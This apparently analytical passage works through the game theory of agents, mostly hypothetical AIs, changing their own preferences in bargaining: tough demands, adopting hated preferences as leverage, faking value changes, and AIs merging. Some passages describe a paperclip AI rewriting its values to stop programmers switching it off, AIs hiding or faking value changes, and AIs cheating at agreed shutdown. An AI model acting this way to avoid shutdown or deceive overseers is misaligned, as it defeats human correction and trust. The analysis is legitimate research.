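- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Others can at least partly observe its utility function.

The first condition is probably enough by itself, but it is likely to hold only when the other two do. Miller and colleagues give an example in which it holds. A villain holds a gun to your head and has a scanner that reads your utility function. He will shoot you and destroy everything you value unless the scanner shows a different one. The best behaviour by your original values then includes changing them, because acting differently while keeping them would not change what the scanner shows.

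The second condition excludes an agent so powerful that it can ignore everyone else. An AI that quickly became the strongest agent in the universe would have no need to influence how others treat it, so it would probably keep its goals. The third condition explains why an agent would really change its preferences instead of pretending to. If an agent can fake the change, doing so always serves its original values better, because others treat it the same way and it can still act on those values. A real change therefore makes sense only when others would probably detect a fake one.

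### Becoming impossible to satisfy

Miller and colleagues apply this to two agents who have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If Ada changes her preferences so that she finds any share below $80 unbearable, Ben will probably give her the $80, because otherwise he gets nothing. If both have made this change, they can't agree on any split and both get nothing.

Ada will refuse $50 only if her new preferences make it no better for her than getting nothing. If she instead came to dread small amounts, and getting nothing most of all, a failed negotiation would be worse for her than before, and she would gladly accept $50.

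Call an agent that has made this change tough and one that hasn't ordinary. By their original values, Ada and Ben get these amounts, with hers first:

| | Ben stays ordinary | Ben turns tough |
|---|---|---|
| Ada stays ordinary | $50, $50 | $20, $80 |
| Ada turns tough | $80, $20 | $0, $0 |

Ada should turn tough if she expects Ben to stay ordinary, but not if she expects him to turn tough too. The game is a version of Chicken, with two equilibria in which exactly one agent turns tough. Nothing in the game determines which agent that will be.

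It also has an equilibrium in which each decides at random. Suppose Ben turns tough with probability p. Ada then expects

50(1 − p) + 20p = 50 − 30p

if she stays ordinary, and

80(1 − p) + 0p = 80 − 80p

if she turns tough. She is willing to leave the choice to chance only if these are equal, which requires p = 0.6. The same calculation applies to Ben. Both then turn tough 36 per cent of the time, so more than a third of negotiations fail. Exactly one of them turns tough 48 per cent of the time, and both stay ordinary in the remaining 16 per cent. Each expects $32, compared with $50 if neither could change.

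The more a tough agent demands, the worse this gets. If a tough agent insists on d dollars, each agent turns tough with probability (d − 50)/50 in equilibrium and expects to receive d(100 − d)/50 dollars.

| A tough agent insists on | Each turns tough with probability | Talks fail | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 20% | 4% | $48 |
| $70 | 40% | 16% | $42 |
| $80 | 60% | 36% | $32 |
| $90 | 80% | 64% | $18 |

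Ada and Ben could avoid the failures by tossing a coin to decide which one turns tough. Each would then expect $50 again. Neither would have a reason to ignore the toss, because the loser does better with $20 than with nothing. But they would have to agree on the coin before either changed. Without that agreement, the outcome may be a mixture of both types, as Miller and colleagues point out for a similar game between "Aggressive" and "Passive" AI systems. Being aggressive helps a system only while enough of the others are passive.

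### Who changes first, and who notices

If Ada changes first and Ben sees it, she gets $80. He can still turn tough, but he would lose $20. This gives both of them a reason to hurry, which is dangerous when news travels slowly. If they live 2 million light years apart, Ben may turn tough during the 2 million years before he learns that Ada has.

A change that the other party doesn't notice is worse than no change. Suppose Ben doesn't realise that Ada has turned tough and insists on the usual $50. She refuses, and both get nothing. If he notices with probability q, she gets 80q dollars on average, which is more than $50 only if q is above 62.5 per cent.

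Ada can make the change easier to see. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could show its code or simplify it so that others can easily work out what it wants. A group of AI systems could also submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions. An AI that showed nothing would still reveal some of its values through its actions. One that operated across light years would probably reveal more, because its code would be stored in many places and it would have to coordinate all of them to hide anything.

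Openness can be harmful, though. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the surrounding fields if he can't tell which it is. If everyone knows the AI has changed itself so that it can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker will take silence to mean that the castle is weak. Suppose a raid loses the AI 10 galaxies and the castle's destruction loses it 50. An AI that can't lie loses 25 on average, while a known liar is always raided and loses only 10.

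Ada might also want her toughness to be temporary, so that it doesn't ruin later deals in which she can't get $80 out of $100. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that hides a virus near its own code to restore its old utility function after a while. The changed AI won't want to revert, so it will spend resources looking for such viruses, and others will trust it less because it might have one. Ada's toughness also has to last longer than Ben is willing to wait, because if he learns that she will be ordinary again tomorrow, he'll put off negotiating until then.

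An agent can secure almost any outcome by changing its preferences if its opponent applies a bargaining rule mechanically. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* considers a player who knows everyone's preferences and lies about their own. Under both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, this player can force any single outcome that both sides prefer to no deal. In the $100 game, Ben could claim that he would rather get nothing than accept any split except $99 for himself and $1 for Ada. If he really came to feel that way, the rule would still give him $99, and he would pass a lie detector test.

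Ben can discourage Ada from turning tough by settling on a policy before she changes her preferences. Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* advises accepting an unfair bargain only when it also leaves the other agent worse off than a fair one would. If Ben follows this advice, Ada gets less by adopting a more selfish idea of fairness. For example, if he considers $50 each fair, he never accepts a split that gives Ada $80, so she'd get nothing by turning tough. But Ben also gives up $20 each time he refuses a tough opponent, so the policy is worthwhile only if Ada learns of it and believes it before she changes.

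### Coming to want what the other side hates

An agent can also gain by adopting a preference for something the other side hates, then accepting resources in exchange for not doing it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that some groups could do this, and counts it as a kind of threat.

Suppose Ada and Ben each hold 50 galaxies, have linear values and leave each other alone. Ada hates one way of using galaxies so much that each galaxy Ben uses that way is as bad for her as losing one of her own. By Ben's original values, that use is a waste. Ben now changes his preferences so that he slightly favors the hated use, valuing a galaxy at 1.02 in that use and at 1 in his original one.

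If they make no deal, Ben puts all his galaxies to the hated use, which is worth 51 to him. Ada still has her 50 galaxies, but the harm cancels out their value, so she is at 0. Suppose instead that she pays him t galaxies and he agrees never to put any galaxy to the hated use. He then has 50 + t and she has 50 − t. Nash's rule maximises

(t − 1)(50 − t),

which peaks halfway between 1 and 50, at t = 25.5. Ada keeps 24.5 galaxies, and Ben uses 75.5 for the purpose he had all along. By his original values, the change has gained him 25.5 galaxies.

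But if Ada refuses the trade, Ben's original values get nothing, because the new Ben really does prefer the hated use and puts all 50 galaxies to it. When he decides whether to change, he is therefore choosing between a certain 50 galaxies and a gamble on 75.5 or none. The gamble gives his original values more galaxies on average only if the chance that Ada agrees is above about 66 per cent.

The amount Ada gives Ben depends on how much the hated use hurts her as well as on how much he enjoys it. In this example, it is 25 times the sum of the harm to Ada per galaxy and the extra value to Ben per galaxy, provided she has that much to give and both gain from the deal.

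| A galaxy in the hated use is worth to Ben | It costs Ada | Ada pays | Ben ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.5 | 13 | 63 |
| 1.02 | 1 | 25.5 | 75.5 |
| 1.02 | 1.5 | 38 | 88 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 37.5 | 87.5 |

So Ben should look for whatever Ada hates most, and he needs to prefer it only slightly. A weak preference also makes a deal easier to enforce, because he gains less by cheating. With 75.5 galaxies and a preference of only 1.02 to 1, he could gain the equivalent of about 1.5 galaxies by cheating, so a small penalty is enough to stop him. If the hated use were worth 1.5 to him, he could gain almost 44, and Ada would need a much better guarantee before she agreed to a deal.

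### Why this is harder to resist than a threat

When Ben threatened to fire a weapon that would lose him a galaxy, Ada could doubt him because he'd have been better off not firing. She can't doubt him now, because if she refuses to negotiate, he will do what she hates out of preference, as he would if she didn't exist. Diffractor's proposal to ignore threats that aren't a side's best response doesn't help her either, because what she hates is now Ben's best response.

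Ben's proposal counts as an offer under his new preferences, because he would do what he is offering to give up even if there were nobody to bargain with. Under his original preferences it counts as a threat, since he would never have wanted to do it if nobody could have given him something to stop. A surrogate goal also changes what an agent cares about for strategic reasons, but its purpose is to make other people's threats harmless.

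Bargaining can reward hateful preferences even when nobody adopts them on purpose. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* discusses coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for a powerful AI that would do what humanity would want after careful reflection. In one version, each person has a delegate in a kind of parliament. The delegates negotiate as though a random draw would decide the vote, which would give even a small group some chance of getting its way. If one person in 100 wants everyone else to suffer the worst punishment an AI can devise, the others will accept a guaranteed punishment up to a hundredth as bad to avoid that risk.

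The post also describes a man called Steve, who wants everyone else punished but will drop the demand for a bonus, such as extra influence over distant galaxies. The more hateful Steve is, the larger his bonus. Steve's hatred is sincere, but under the same procedure other people could get a bonus by learning to hate.

Ada may be able to make the same change as Ben. Suppose each comes to prefer slightly a use that costs the other 1 per galaxy. Their positions are identical again, so they agree that both will abstain and each keeps 50 galaxies. Neither gains anything, but they now depend on the talks succeeding. If the talks fail, each loses its own 50 galaxies to a use that its original values find worthless, and also suffers 50 from what the other does. With a 10 per cent chance of failure, the results by their original values are:

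| Who changes | Ada expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 50 | 50 |
| only Ben | 22 | 68 |
| both | 40 | 40 |

Ada and Ben each expect more if they change, whatever the other does. So both change and expect 40 each, when they could have had 50 each if neither changed. Unlike the toughness game, this is a prisoner's dilemma, as long as the chance of failure is below about a third. Above that, neither expects to gain by changing.

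### Refusing to pay for preferences adopted for gain

Ada could announce that she'll pay people who have always wanted the hated use but nobody who came to want it for the money. If Ben believes her, he expects to lose everything by changing, so he keeps his values. He will be deterred even if he thinks she might not recognise his change, as long as he puts the chance that she will above about 34 per cent.

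A preference adopted to win a larger share is hard to recognise. Ben's new preference is as real as anyone else's, so Ada won't find a lie by examining his mind as it is now or by watching what he does when nobody can pay him. She has to find out how he came to have the preference. Miller and colleagues think that others could partly predict the changes an AI would make to influence them. Ada can be suspicious if the preference appeared shortly before the talks, Ben loses very little by having it, and it concerns the thing she hates most. But someone with an unlucky combination of sincere tastes would look the same. Each time she refuses to pay a sincere person in Ben's position, she ends up with 0 instead of 24.5.

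People may not know their own motives. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes two hypothetical animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who both say they oppose the suffering of any sentient being. Todd means it, but Jeff believes that everyone would agree with him if they knew the facts, and if he found out that well-informed people still chose to eat meat, he would want them punished. According to the post, nobody could tell the two apart in a political conversation, and Todd can't prove that he isn't like Jeff. It would be at least as hard to tell whether someone wanted to punish others partly to gain influence. Ben could also blur his motives deliberately, for instance by spending years among people who admire the hated use until he came to share their view.

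Even if Ada knows that Ben changed his preferences for gain, she has a reason to give him a larger share, because refusing would lose her 24.5 galaxies without restoring his old values. She may therefore have to change her own preferences to make her refusal believable. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could come to hate giving in to blackmail and make sure that potential blackmailers know it. But they find blackmail hard to define. Someone who won't settle for less than $80 out of $100 seems close to a blackmailer, someone who asks for $50 doesn't, and a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 clearly isn't one. The AI might also want to keep bribing some of its enemies to become allies, and a crude aversion to rewarding hostile agents would prevent that.

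They suggest similar changes against "Pascal's mugging", in which someone threatens an astronomically large harm that he almost certainly can't carry out. A stranger might tell an AI that wants paperclips that he controls an infinite universe and will wipe out paperclips everywhere unless it hands over a few resources. Even if the AI gives this a probability of one in a trillion, the possible loss may be large enough to make complying look worthwhile. The AI could protect itself by coming to enjoy revenge on anyone who tries this, or by ceasing to care about such unlikely disasters.

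Ada could protect herself in the same way by no longer caring about the use she hates. If Ben sees this before he changes, he has nothing to gain by changing, so he keeps his original purpose and Ada loses nothing, judged by her original values. But if somebody else later puts galaxies to that use for their own reasons, she'll no longer try to stop them.

### Counting only old preferences

A rule could ignore motives and count only the preferences people held before a fixed date. Ben's new preference would then earn him nothing, whether he adopted it for gain or after honest reflection. This rule and the old records that Kosoy's AI might use would be equally unfair to people who had honestly changed their minds and to new AI systems.

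The rule has a further weakness when agents own their galaxies and use them as they like. It can stop Ben's new preference from counting in the negotiation, but it can't stop him from acting on it. If he has already changed, Ada still loses 50 when he puts his galaxies to the use she hates, so she may pay him privately not to, even under the rule. The rule works best if one authority enforces every agreement and forbids private payments, which it would have to be able to recognise.

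The cut-off date also has to be early enough, because if people expect a cut-off next year, those who want to change their preferences for gain will do so this year. An earlier date would exclude those changes, but it would also exclude a larger number of honest ones. Ben could also have a child and shape its preferences before birth. The child would have held the hated preference all its life and never changed it for gain. The rule could trace preferences back to the people who shaped them, but parents, teachers and designers influence everyone's values to some extent, and it's unclear how far back to go.

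Alternatively, a mediator could work out how each agent would want to change its preferences, apply Nash's rule to the changed preferences, and divide the galaxies accordingly before anybody changes. Nobody could then gain by actually changing. If both Ada and Ben can change their preferences, each gets 50 galaxies and they avoid the risk of failed talks. But if only Ben can, the mediator gives him 75.5 galaxies for a preference he never adopts, and Ada is no better off than if he had adopted it.

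### Forbidding the act

A ban on the hated use makes it unnecessary to work out why Ben wants it. Both sides keep 50 without a deal, because Ben can't use his galaxies that way and Ada has no reason to offer him anything. He then gains nothing by changing his preferences to want the hated use. Someone who sincerely wants it loses something under the ban, but if the preference is as weak as Ben's, the loss is only 1 out of 51.

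Somebody has to enforce the ban inside Ben's galaxies, which may be millions of light years away. Forethought's nightwatchman, the powerful AI that would travel on every probe, could do this if it could observe how people used their galaxies.

Deciding what to ban is harder. Nearly everyone agrees that torture should be banned, but Ada may also hate things that harm no one, such as an insult to her religion written in stars. Ben needs only one legal way to upset her, and a short list of forbidden acts would leave him many. If the law instead banned whatever people strongly objected to, Ada could come to find Ben's original purpose unbearable and have it banned. Forethought warns that under majority rule, a majority could ban things it doesn't especially value even if a minority values them highly.

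*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes that an AI ignore any preference about Steve unless it amounts to concern for his wellbeing or Steve would approve of counting it. The same rule protects everyone else. Even if the fanatics are sincere, they can then no longer use the prospect of a terrible punishment to make others accept a milder one. Like a ban, this rule depends on what a preference is for, so applying it doesn't require knowing where the preference came from.

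However, it protects Steve only from preferences about Steve. It wouldn't help Ada, who hates what Ben wants to do with his own galaxies, because Ben's preference isn't about her. Extending the rule to everything she cares about would give her a veto over his whole life. Some fanatics might say that they want to punish heretics for the heretics' own good, so someone would have to decide what counts as concern for another person's wellbeing. The rule also applies to a single AI acting for everyone, so it wouldn't restrain independent owners unless they agreed to let such an AI govern them.

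### Inviting enemies to help

An agent can also change its preferences to benefit from others' hostility. Miller and colleagues, who cite a 2019 podcast by Robert Wiblin for the idea, imagine a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies. It visibly changes itself so that it still wants paperclips in general but suffers enormously whenever anyone makes a green one. Enemies who want to hurt it then make green paperclips, which increases the number of paperclips, as it originally wanted.

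Suppose Ben has an enemy, Carla, who would use 30 galaxies to hurt him. If he comes to hate the pursuit of a particular version of his original purpose more than anything else she could do, she'll devote the 30 galaxies to that version. By his original values, he gains 30 galaxies that he could never have gotten from her by trade.

But the new Ben will want to give Carla galaxies to stop. If he gives her 15, his original values lose those 15 as well as the 30 she would have used. To prevent this, when he acquires the new hatred, he also has to become unwilling to make such a deal. He has to become unwilling to fight too, since he might otherwise use his own galaxies to stop her.

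Whether the trick works also depends on what Carla wants. If she wants the present Ben to suffer, she may use her galaxies as he planned even after she learns why he changed, because his suffering is real. If she opposes the purpose he used to serve, she'll see that his plan promotes it and find another way to hurt him.

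## Taking on part of the other side's values

Ada becomes a worse partner if she turns tough or comes to want what Ben hates. But she can also gain by coming to care about what he wants, because he can then trust her in situations where he would otherwise have to protect himself.

Suppose each of them can either arm or disarm. They end up with these numbers of galaxies, hers first:

| | Ben disarms | Ben arms |
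|---|---|---|
| Ada disarms | 50, 50 | 10, 60 |
| Ada arms | 60, 10 | 30, 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if both are selfish they both arm and get 30.

Ada now adds a fraction w of Ben's galaxies to her utility. If she expects him to disarm, disarming is worth 50 + 50w to her and arming is worth 60 + 10w, so she disarms when w is above 1/4. If she expects him to arm, disarming is worth 10 + 60w and arming is worth 30 + 30w, so she disarms only when w is above 2/3.

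If Ada gives Ben's values a weight between 1/4 and 2/3, she does whatever she expects him to do. If he has made the same change, they can both disarm and get 50 galaxies each, which is 20 more than before by their original values. They might still both arm if each expects the other to. With a weight above 2/3, Ada always disarms, but a selfish Ben could then arm, take 60 galaxies and leave her with 10, so a moderate weight is safer than a high one.

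*Moral Prisoners* proposes a smaller change, in which each player comes to dislike being the only one who defects. Here Ada only needs to dislike this more than she dislikes losing 10 galaxies, and she can stay selfish about everything else. If she instead cares about Ben in general, with a weight of 0.4, she will later give him any galaxy worth more than 2.5 times as much to him as to her, which is a loss by her original values.

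### How sure each side has to be

The change works only if the other side knows about it. *Moral Prisoners* points out that if both players change secretly, each may still expect the other to defect, so both defect. Ben would also like to fake the change, since he gets 60 galaxies if Ada disarms and he doesn't. As with toughness, a real change helps only if others would probably detect a fake one.

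Suppose Ada thinks Ben's change is real with probability q, in which case he will disarm, and that otherwise he will arm. She disarms if

(40w − 10)q > (20 − 30w)(1 − q).

| Weight Ada gives Ben's galaxies | She disarms if her confidence in him is above |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85% |
| 0.4 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 12.5% |

By her original values, disarming gets her 10 + 40q galaxies on average, which beats the 30 from mutual arming only if q is above 50 per cent. With a weight of 0.5 or more, she would trust Ben when she shouldn't. A weight of about 0.43 gives her new self the same 50 per cent threshold for disarming as her old self.

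Miller and colleagues point out that the ability to make such changes affects even agents who don't use it. They compare it to a spell you could cast on yourself before a first date or a criminal trial that forces you to tell the truth. Once everyone knows you could cast it, people become suspicious if you don't. Reputation also matters less, because an AI that has broken a promise can win back trust by rewriting itself, so it has less to lose by breaking the promise.

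One paper opens with a story about an AI that wants only paperclips and whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would realise that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. If it would otherwise have had a 30 per cent chance of surviving to use all 100 galaxies for paperclips, an expected 30, and the change secures it 50, it gains 20 galaxies by its original values. Later it gives a third of the weight to humanity as a whole, because people other than the programmers could switch it off too.

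### Merging into one agent

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, takes the idea further. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which involves haggling and enforcing contracts, or they can merge and then have to make managers and staff work for the new owners. Two AI systems could merge by building a third AI that maximises a weighted sum of their utility functions,

wA·uA + wB·uB,

and giving it everything they own. They would have to check it only once, while building it. Dai thinks this is much easier than checking what code an existing AI is running.

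The merged utility function can replace a series of trades. In the earlier example, a near galaxy is worth 9 to Ben and a far one 1/9, while Ada values them all at 1. A successor that gives Ada's and Ben's values equal weight uses the near galaxies for Ben's purpose and the far ones for Ada's, so each gets 90, as they could have by trading. It would do the same with any weights less unequal than nine to one, so Ada and Ben have little reason to bargain over the exact weights.

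The weights matter far more if both sides have linear values and consider all the galaxies equally good. Maximizing a weighted sum then gives everything to the side with more weight, even if the weights are 51 and 49. To avoid this, the two sides can write a division of the galaxies into the successor's design, or have the successor draw its weights by lottery, with odds they have bargained over.

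The plan for a jointly built AI, from the discussion of *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, has four steps:

1. The two AIs bargain about the design of a joint AI.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both originals shut down, and the new AI pursues their combined goals.

A sceptic replies that either side could cheat at the last step by not shutting down. In his business experience, almost every deal involves some cheating, in a new form each time. The proposer answers that the two AIs can design the process so that any deviation helps the other side.

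For example, Ada and Ben could each start with 50 galaxies and hand them over to the successor one at a time. They could build the successor so that it serves only Ada if Ben stops, and only Ben if Ada stops. If Ben stops after ten, he has 40 galaxies left, while Ada and the successor have 60 between them. If either of them refuses to shut down after handing over everything, they have no galaxies left to fight with. But the successor can't punish cheating it doesn't detect. Ben might have hidden some galaxies from the start, or put a flaw in the design that Ada doesn't understand.

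The sceptic also worries that a paperclip maximiser might arm itself before merging. The proposer would rather merge than fight if a war would destroy more than the merger gives to paperclips, so the paperclip maximiser has a reason to build weapons that make war more destructive. The proposer replies that the maximiser needn't build them, because both sides can predict the arms race and take it into account when they set the weights. If the maximiser has a button that could destroy half of what the other side values, the merged AI will care more about paperclips. Setting the weights this way avoids the waste of an arms race, but it rewards the power to do harm, as the CoCo value does.

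Another participant doubts that the bargaining could begin. Setting the weights requires estimating who would win a war and with what losses, so both sides have to reveal their secrets to a neutral judge that controls enough resources to prevent cheating. That judge would already be much like the merged AI. Meanwhile, a side that is growing stronger can drag out the talks.

Agents that can't merge could stay separate and each adopt the same combined utility function. Oesterheld argues that collaborators, even those too far apart ever to meet, get the full gains from trade only if they all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. Dai suggests that a trusted third party could verify that each agent has made the change. But as groups combine, there may eventually be only two left, with no third party to check them.

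Mergers may also be bad for anyone left out. The economist Robin Hanson hoped that humans could retire comfortably among far more capable machines if the machines used the same laws to keep the peace with humans as with each other. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* replies that AIs that can merge won't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. It adds that an AI that lets humans shut it down probably can't merge with one that doesn't, which could put the first AI at a competitive disadvantage.

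### When the parties expect different things

A fixed weighted sum has a flaw if Ada and Ben disagree about facts as well as values. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* gives an example in which two AIs are each 90 per cent sure of a different combination. A correct guess is worth 3, and not guessing is worth 2. On its own, each AI would guess and expect 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance and expect only 1.35 from a guess, so it would not guess. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

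Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what a joint machine should do instead. He looks for Pareto optimal policies, which nobody can improve for one party without making them worse for the other, where each party judges by its own beliefs. He proves that such a machine must choose its actions to maximise

wA·PA·EA(uA) + wB·PB·EB(uB).

PA is the probability Ada would have assigned in advance to everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions. EA(uA) is the utility she would now expect, by her own beliefs. The terms for Ben work the same way. The machine therefore never averages their beliefs, and it shifts weight towards whoever predicted its observations better.

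In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets a value of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

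The formula produces this result when Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the robot sees red, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, which gives her 90 per cent of the total weight. Giving her the whole cake is best whenever she has more than two thirds of the weight, so she gets all of it. If they had been only 60 per cent sure of their predictions, neither would have reached two thirds and the robot would have halved the cake. Both would want this too, because the bet would have been worth only 18 to each.

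These shifts accumulate over repeated events. Suppose Ada gives each event in a series a 60 per cent chance, and Ben gives each a 40 per cent chance. If the first ten all happen, her weight relative to his grows about 58-fold. If they started with equal weights, he now has less than 2 per cent of the total. Ben agreed to this because he expected the events to go his way, but a few confident mistakes can leave a party with almost no influence over the future.

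If the parties have the same beliefs, every observation changes both weights by the same factor, so the machine maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed relative weights. Critch's theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Bob only has evidence that Alice hasn't seen, she would do better to learn from him than to bet against him, and might give up some of her weight for the information.

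Parties can also gain by lying about their beliefs, as Critch acknowledges. Suppose Alice agrees with Bob that the cake has a 90 per cent chance of looking green. If she says so, the weights stay the same and each gets half. If she says the chance is 50 per cent, the robot gives her the whole cake when it sees red and halves it when it sees green. Her expected utility is then 21, and Bob's is 18. The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. A machine that ignores one party completely is Pareto optimal, so that party still has to bargain for a share that is better than no deal.

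### One change that leads to another

Critch's machine keeps both original utility functions and changes only their weights, whereas agents that rewrite their own values risk losing the originals. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. To trust each other, both change their utility functions to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally, which they expect to produce more of both.

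Then they meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It credibly threatens war unless they adopt its values. These numbers of galaxies are invented, but they fit the story:

| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by the allies' shared function |
|---|---|---|---|
| they never ally | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| they ally and meet nobody | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| they ally and fight the third AI | 20 | 20 | 20 |
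| they ally and accept its demand | 0 | 90 | 45 |

Both allies accept, because 45 is more than 20. The former paperclip maximiser approved each change according to the values it held at the time, and it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

As a remedy, Miller and colleagues suggest that when the AI first changes its utility function, it also makes itself strongly averse to any later change that would be worse by its original values. If it does this every time, each new change has to be an improvement by all its earlier utility functions as well as its current one. The paperclip maximiser would then refuse the demand, because war would leave 20 galaxies of paperclips and surrender would leave none.

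But the paperclip maximiser's ally, the former thumbtack maximiser, might still surrender. Surrender is better for it by the shared function and much better by its original one, so surrendering passes the same test and the ally changes sides. The paperclip maximiser then faces two enemies. The remedy also does not protect against a threat to destroy every paperclip, since surrender would be no worse than fighting.

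It also reduces trust. A partner wants the new values to last, and Miller and colleagues observe that the partner will trust those values less if the AI's earlier values make them easier to erase. Suppose a different stranger offers the alliance's paperclip side 120 galaxies of paperclips and no thumbtacks. This is worth 60 by the shared function and 120 by the original one, so the former paperclip maximiser may accept. The thumbtack maximiser then gets nothing, even though its partner followed the rule.

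The allies can prevent both betrayals if each refuses any change that is worse by *either* side's original values. Neither could then turn against the other, but they would have to fight wars that one of them could have avoided. They would need to agree to this before forming the alliance, when each still has something to offer.

Alliances of this kind tend to preserve values. The paperclip maximiser gives up half its concern for paperclips, and the thumbtack maximiser gains the same amount of concern for them. Miller and colleagues call this "conservation of preferences" and admit that it conflicts somewhat with their view that agents readily abandon their goals.

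### Finding out what one already wants

People also change their minds through reflection, without considering how others will react. A strategic change is meant to influence someone else, so the agent gains nothing from it if nobody notices. Reflection can help even an agent who lives alone, because the agent may discover that an option it was about to choose comes in better and worse versions.

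*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) models this kind of reflection. In its example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and each sees any division as a gain for one and a loss for the other. After some thought, the arborist realises she wants the seeds and the baker realises he wants the rind, so both can get what they want.

In the model, an agent starts with a rough list of options and splits one into finer versions, without knowing in advance how much it will like each. The main assumption, called the Refinement Reflection Principle, is that the value the agent now puts on the option equals the value it expects to put on it after reflection. So the agent expects to gain from being able to choose the best version, not from liking the option more on average. For example, if an option worth 10 splits into equally likely versions worth 14 and 6,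 the agent can pick the 14. Reflection stops being worthwhile when the expected gain from another round is too small to justify the effort.

In London and Mohseni's bargaining model, two agents start by dividing a single good by Nash's rule. On reflection, they learn that the good has two parts, which they can divide separately. Each agent's utility is then a weighted sum of what it gets from the parts, and each part gives constant or diminishing returns. The agents' uncertainties about their own values are independent and continuous. London and Mohseni prove that if there is some chance that the two agents weight the parts differently, both expect to do better after reflection.

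Ada and Ben might discover that stars account for 80 per cent of what she wants from a galaxy, while planets account for 80 per cent of what he wants. If they split everything equally, each gets 50 per cent of what they want. If she takes all the stars and he takes all the planets, each gets 80 per cent. If the figures were 60 per cent, the same division would give each of them 60 per cent, and if they wanted exactly the same things, they would stay at 50. London and Mohseni prove that, with linear values, the product of the two sides' gains rises as the weights they place on different goods diverge.

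With linear values and nothing for either side if talks fail, neither can lose by reflecting, because Nash's rule guarantees each at least half of what it thinks everything is worth, which is all they had before. With diminishing values, a side can lose, so the theorem seems too general as stated. Suppose Ada's values are linear, and reflection will show Ben that his utility is either his share of the galaxies or the fourth root of that share, with equal probability. They care almost equally about the two parts, so dividing them separately gains very little. Before Ben reflects, Nash's rule uses the average of his two possible utility functions and gives Ada about 68 galaxies. Afterwards she gets about 50 or about 80, which averages 65, so she would rather he didn't reflect.

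London and Mohseni also argue that reflection by one side usually turns a zero-sum conflict, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, into one where both can gain. They assume that what an agent discovers about its own payoffs is independent of what happens to its opponent's. This assumption is reasonable for a quarrel over an orange but not for chess or poker, where the rules make one player's win the other's loss.

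An outsider may find it hard to tell whether someone's new values come from reflection or strategy. A baker who says he has come to love seeds might be sincere, or he might want the arborist to pay him for them.

### Does competition make everyone want the same thing?

If agents keep changing their values to become better partners and rivals, they may all end up with nearly the same values. Miller and colleagues think this could happen if many AIs compete for resources they need to survive, falling slightly behind is fatal, all the AIs have the same technology, and they don't coordinate to limit the competition.

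Suppose Bill's utility function gives 50 per cent of its weight to not betraying friends, and Cindy's gives 51 per cent. Other things being equal, you would choose Cindy as an ally. Bill then has a reason to move to 52 per cent, and Cindy has a reason to go higher still. An AI that keeps more weight on its original goal, such as making paperclips, gets fewer allies and fewer resources, and eventually dies. The survivors give almost all their weight to the values that best influence others, much as perfect competition drives firms' profits to zero.

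An agent that changes its values may still keep some of its original goals. An AI that began by wanting paperclips, and accepted only changes that increased the expected number of paperclips, would never stop caring about them entirely. In the story that opens the paper, the AI still devotes enormous resources to its remaining concern for paperclips, and most of the other AIs have come to care a little about paperclips and humans through forming alliances.

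In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, Millidge doubts that competition produces sameness. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that offers few obvious niches, yet no single super-plankton has replaced all the others. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for the rest, so species specialise. When one species becomes common, others gain by evolving to counter it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Millidge adds that human kindness and friendship evolved under competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't.

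Miller and colleagues accept that the best values may differ between the edge of a black hole and the space between galaxies, or may depend on what everyone else wants. But they suggest that AIs might still share one general utility function that determines which values to adopt in each place.

Millidge's critics object more to his hopes for kindness. One commenter distinguishes caring about a friend for the friend's sake from cooperating out of self-interest, and argues that a clever AI can work out when cooperation benefits it and will betray its allies as soon as it no longer does. Another points out that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only companies would be dead. Millidge agrees that competition doesn't always produce goodness and that cooperation among AIs need not include humans. He also lists conditions for cooperative values to evolve, including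 roughly equal power, repeated dealings and limits on how much agents can calculate, and says AIs may not meet them.

Plankton are good evidence that competitors can stay different, but they don't show that any competitor keeps the values it started with. Ada and Ben could end up as two very different specialists who have both lost the goals they originally wanted the galaxies for.

The agents could protect their original values by agreeing to limit how much of their utility functions they give up. Each would be tempted to cheat, and Miller and colleagues worry that an AI might do so in a way that only one neighbour could see. Millidge expects AIs to monitor each other much better than people can, which would make such an agreement easier to keep. They could also merge while they still cared about different things. But a merged AI that sends out probes would face the same problem again, because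 over millions of years each probe might develop values of its own.

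## Evidence from delegates, evolving populations and AI negotiators

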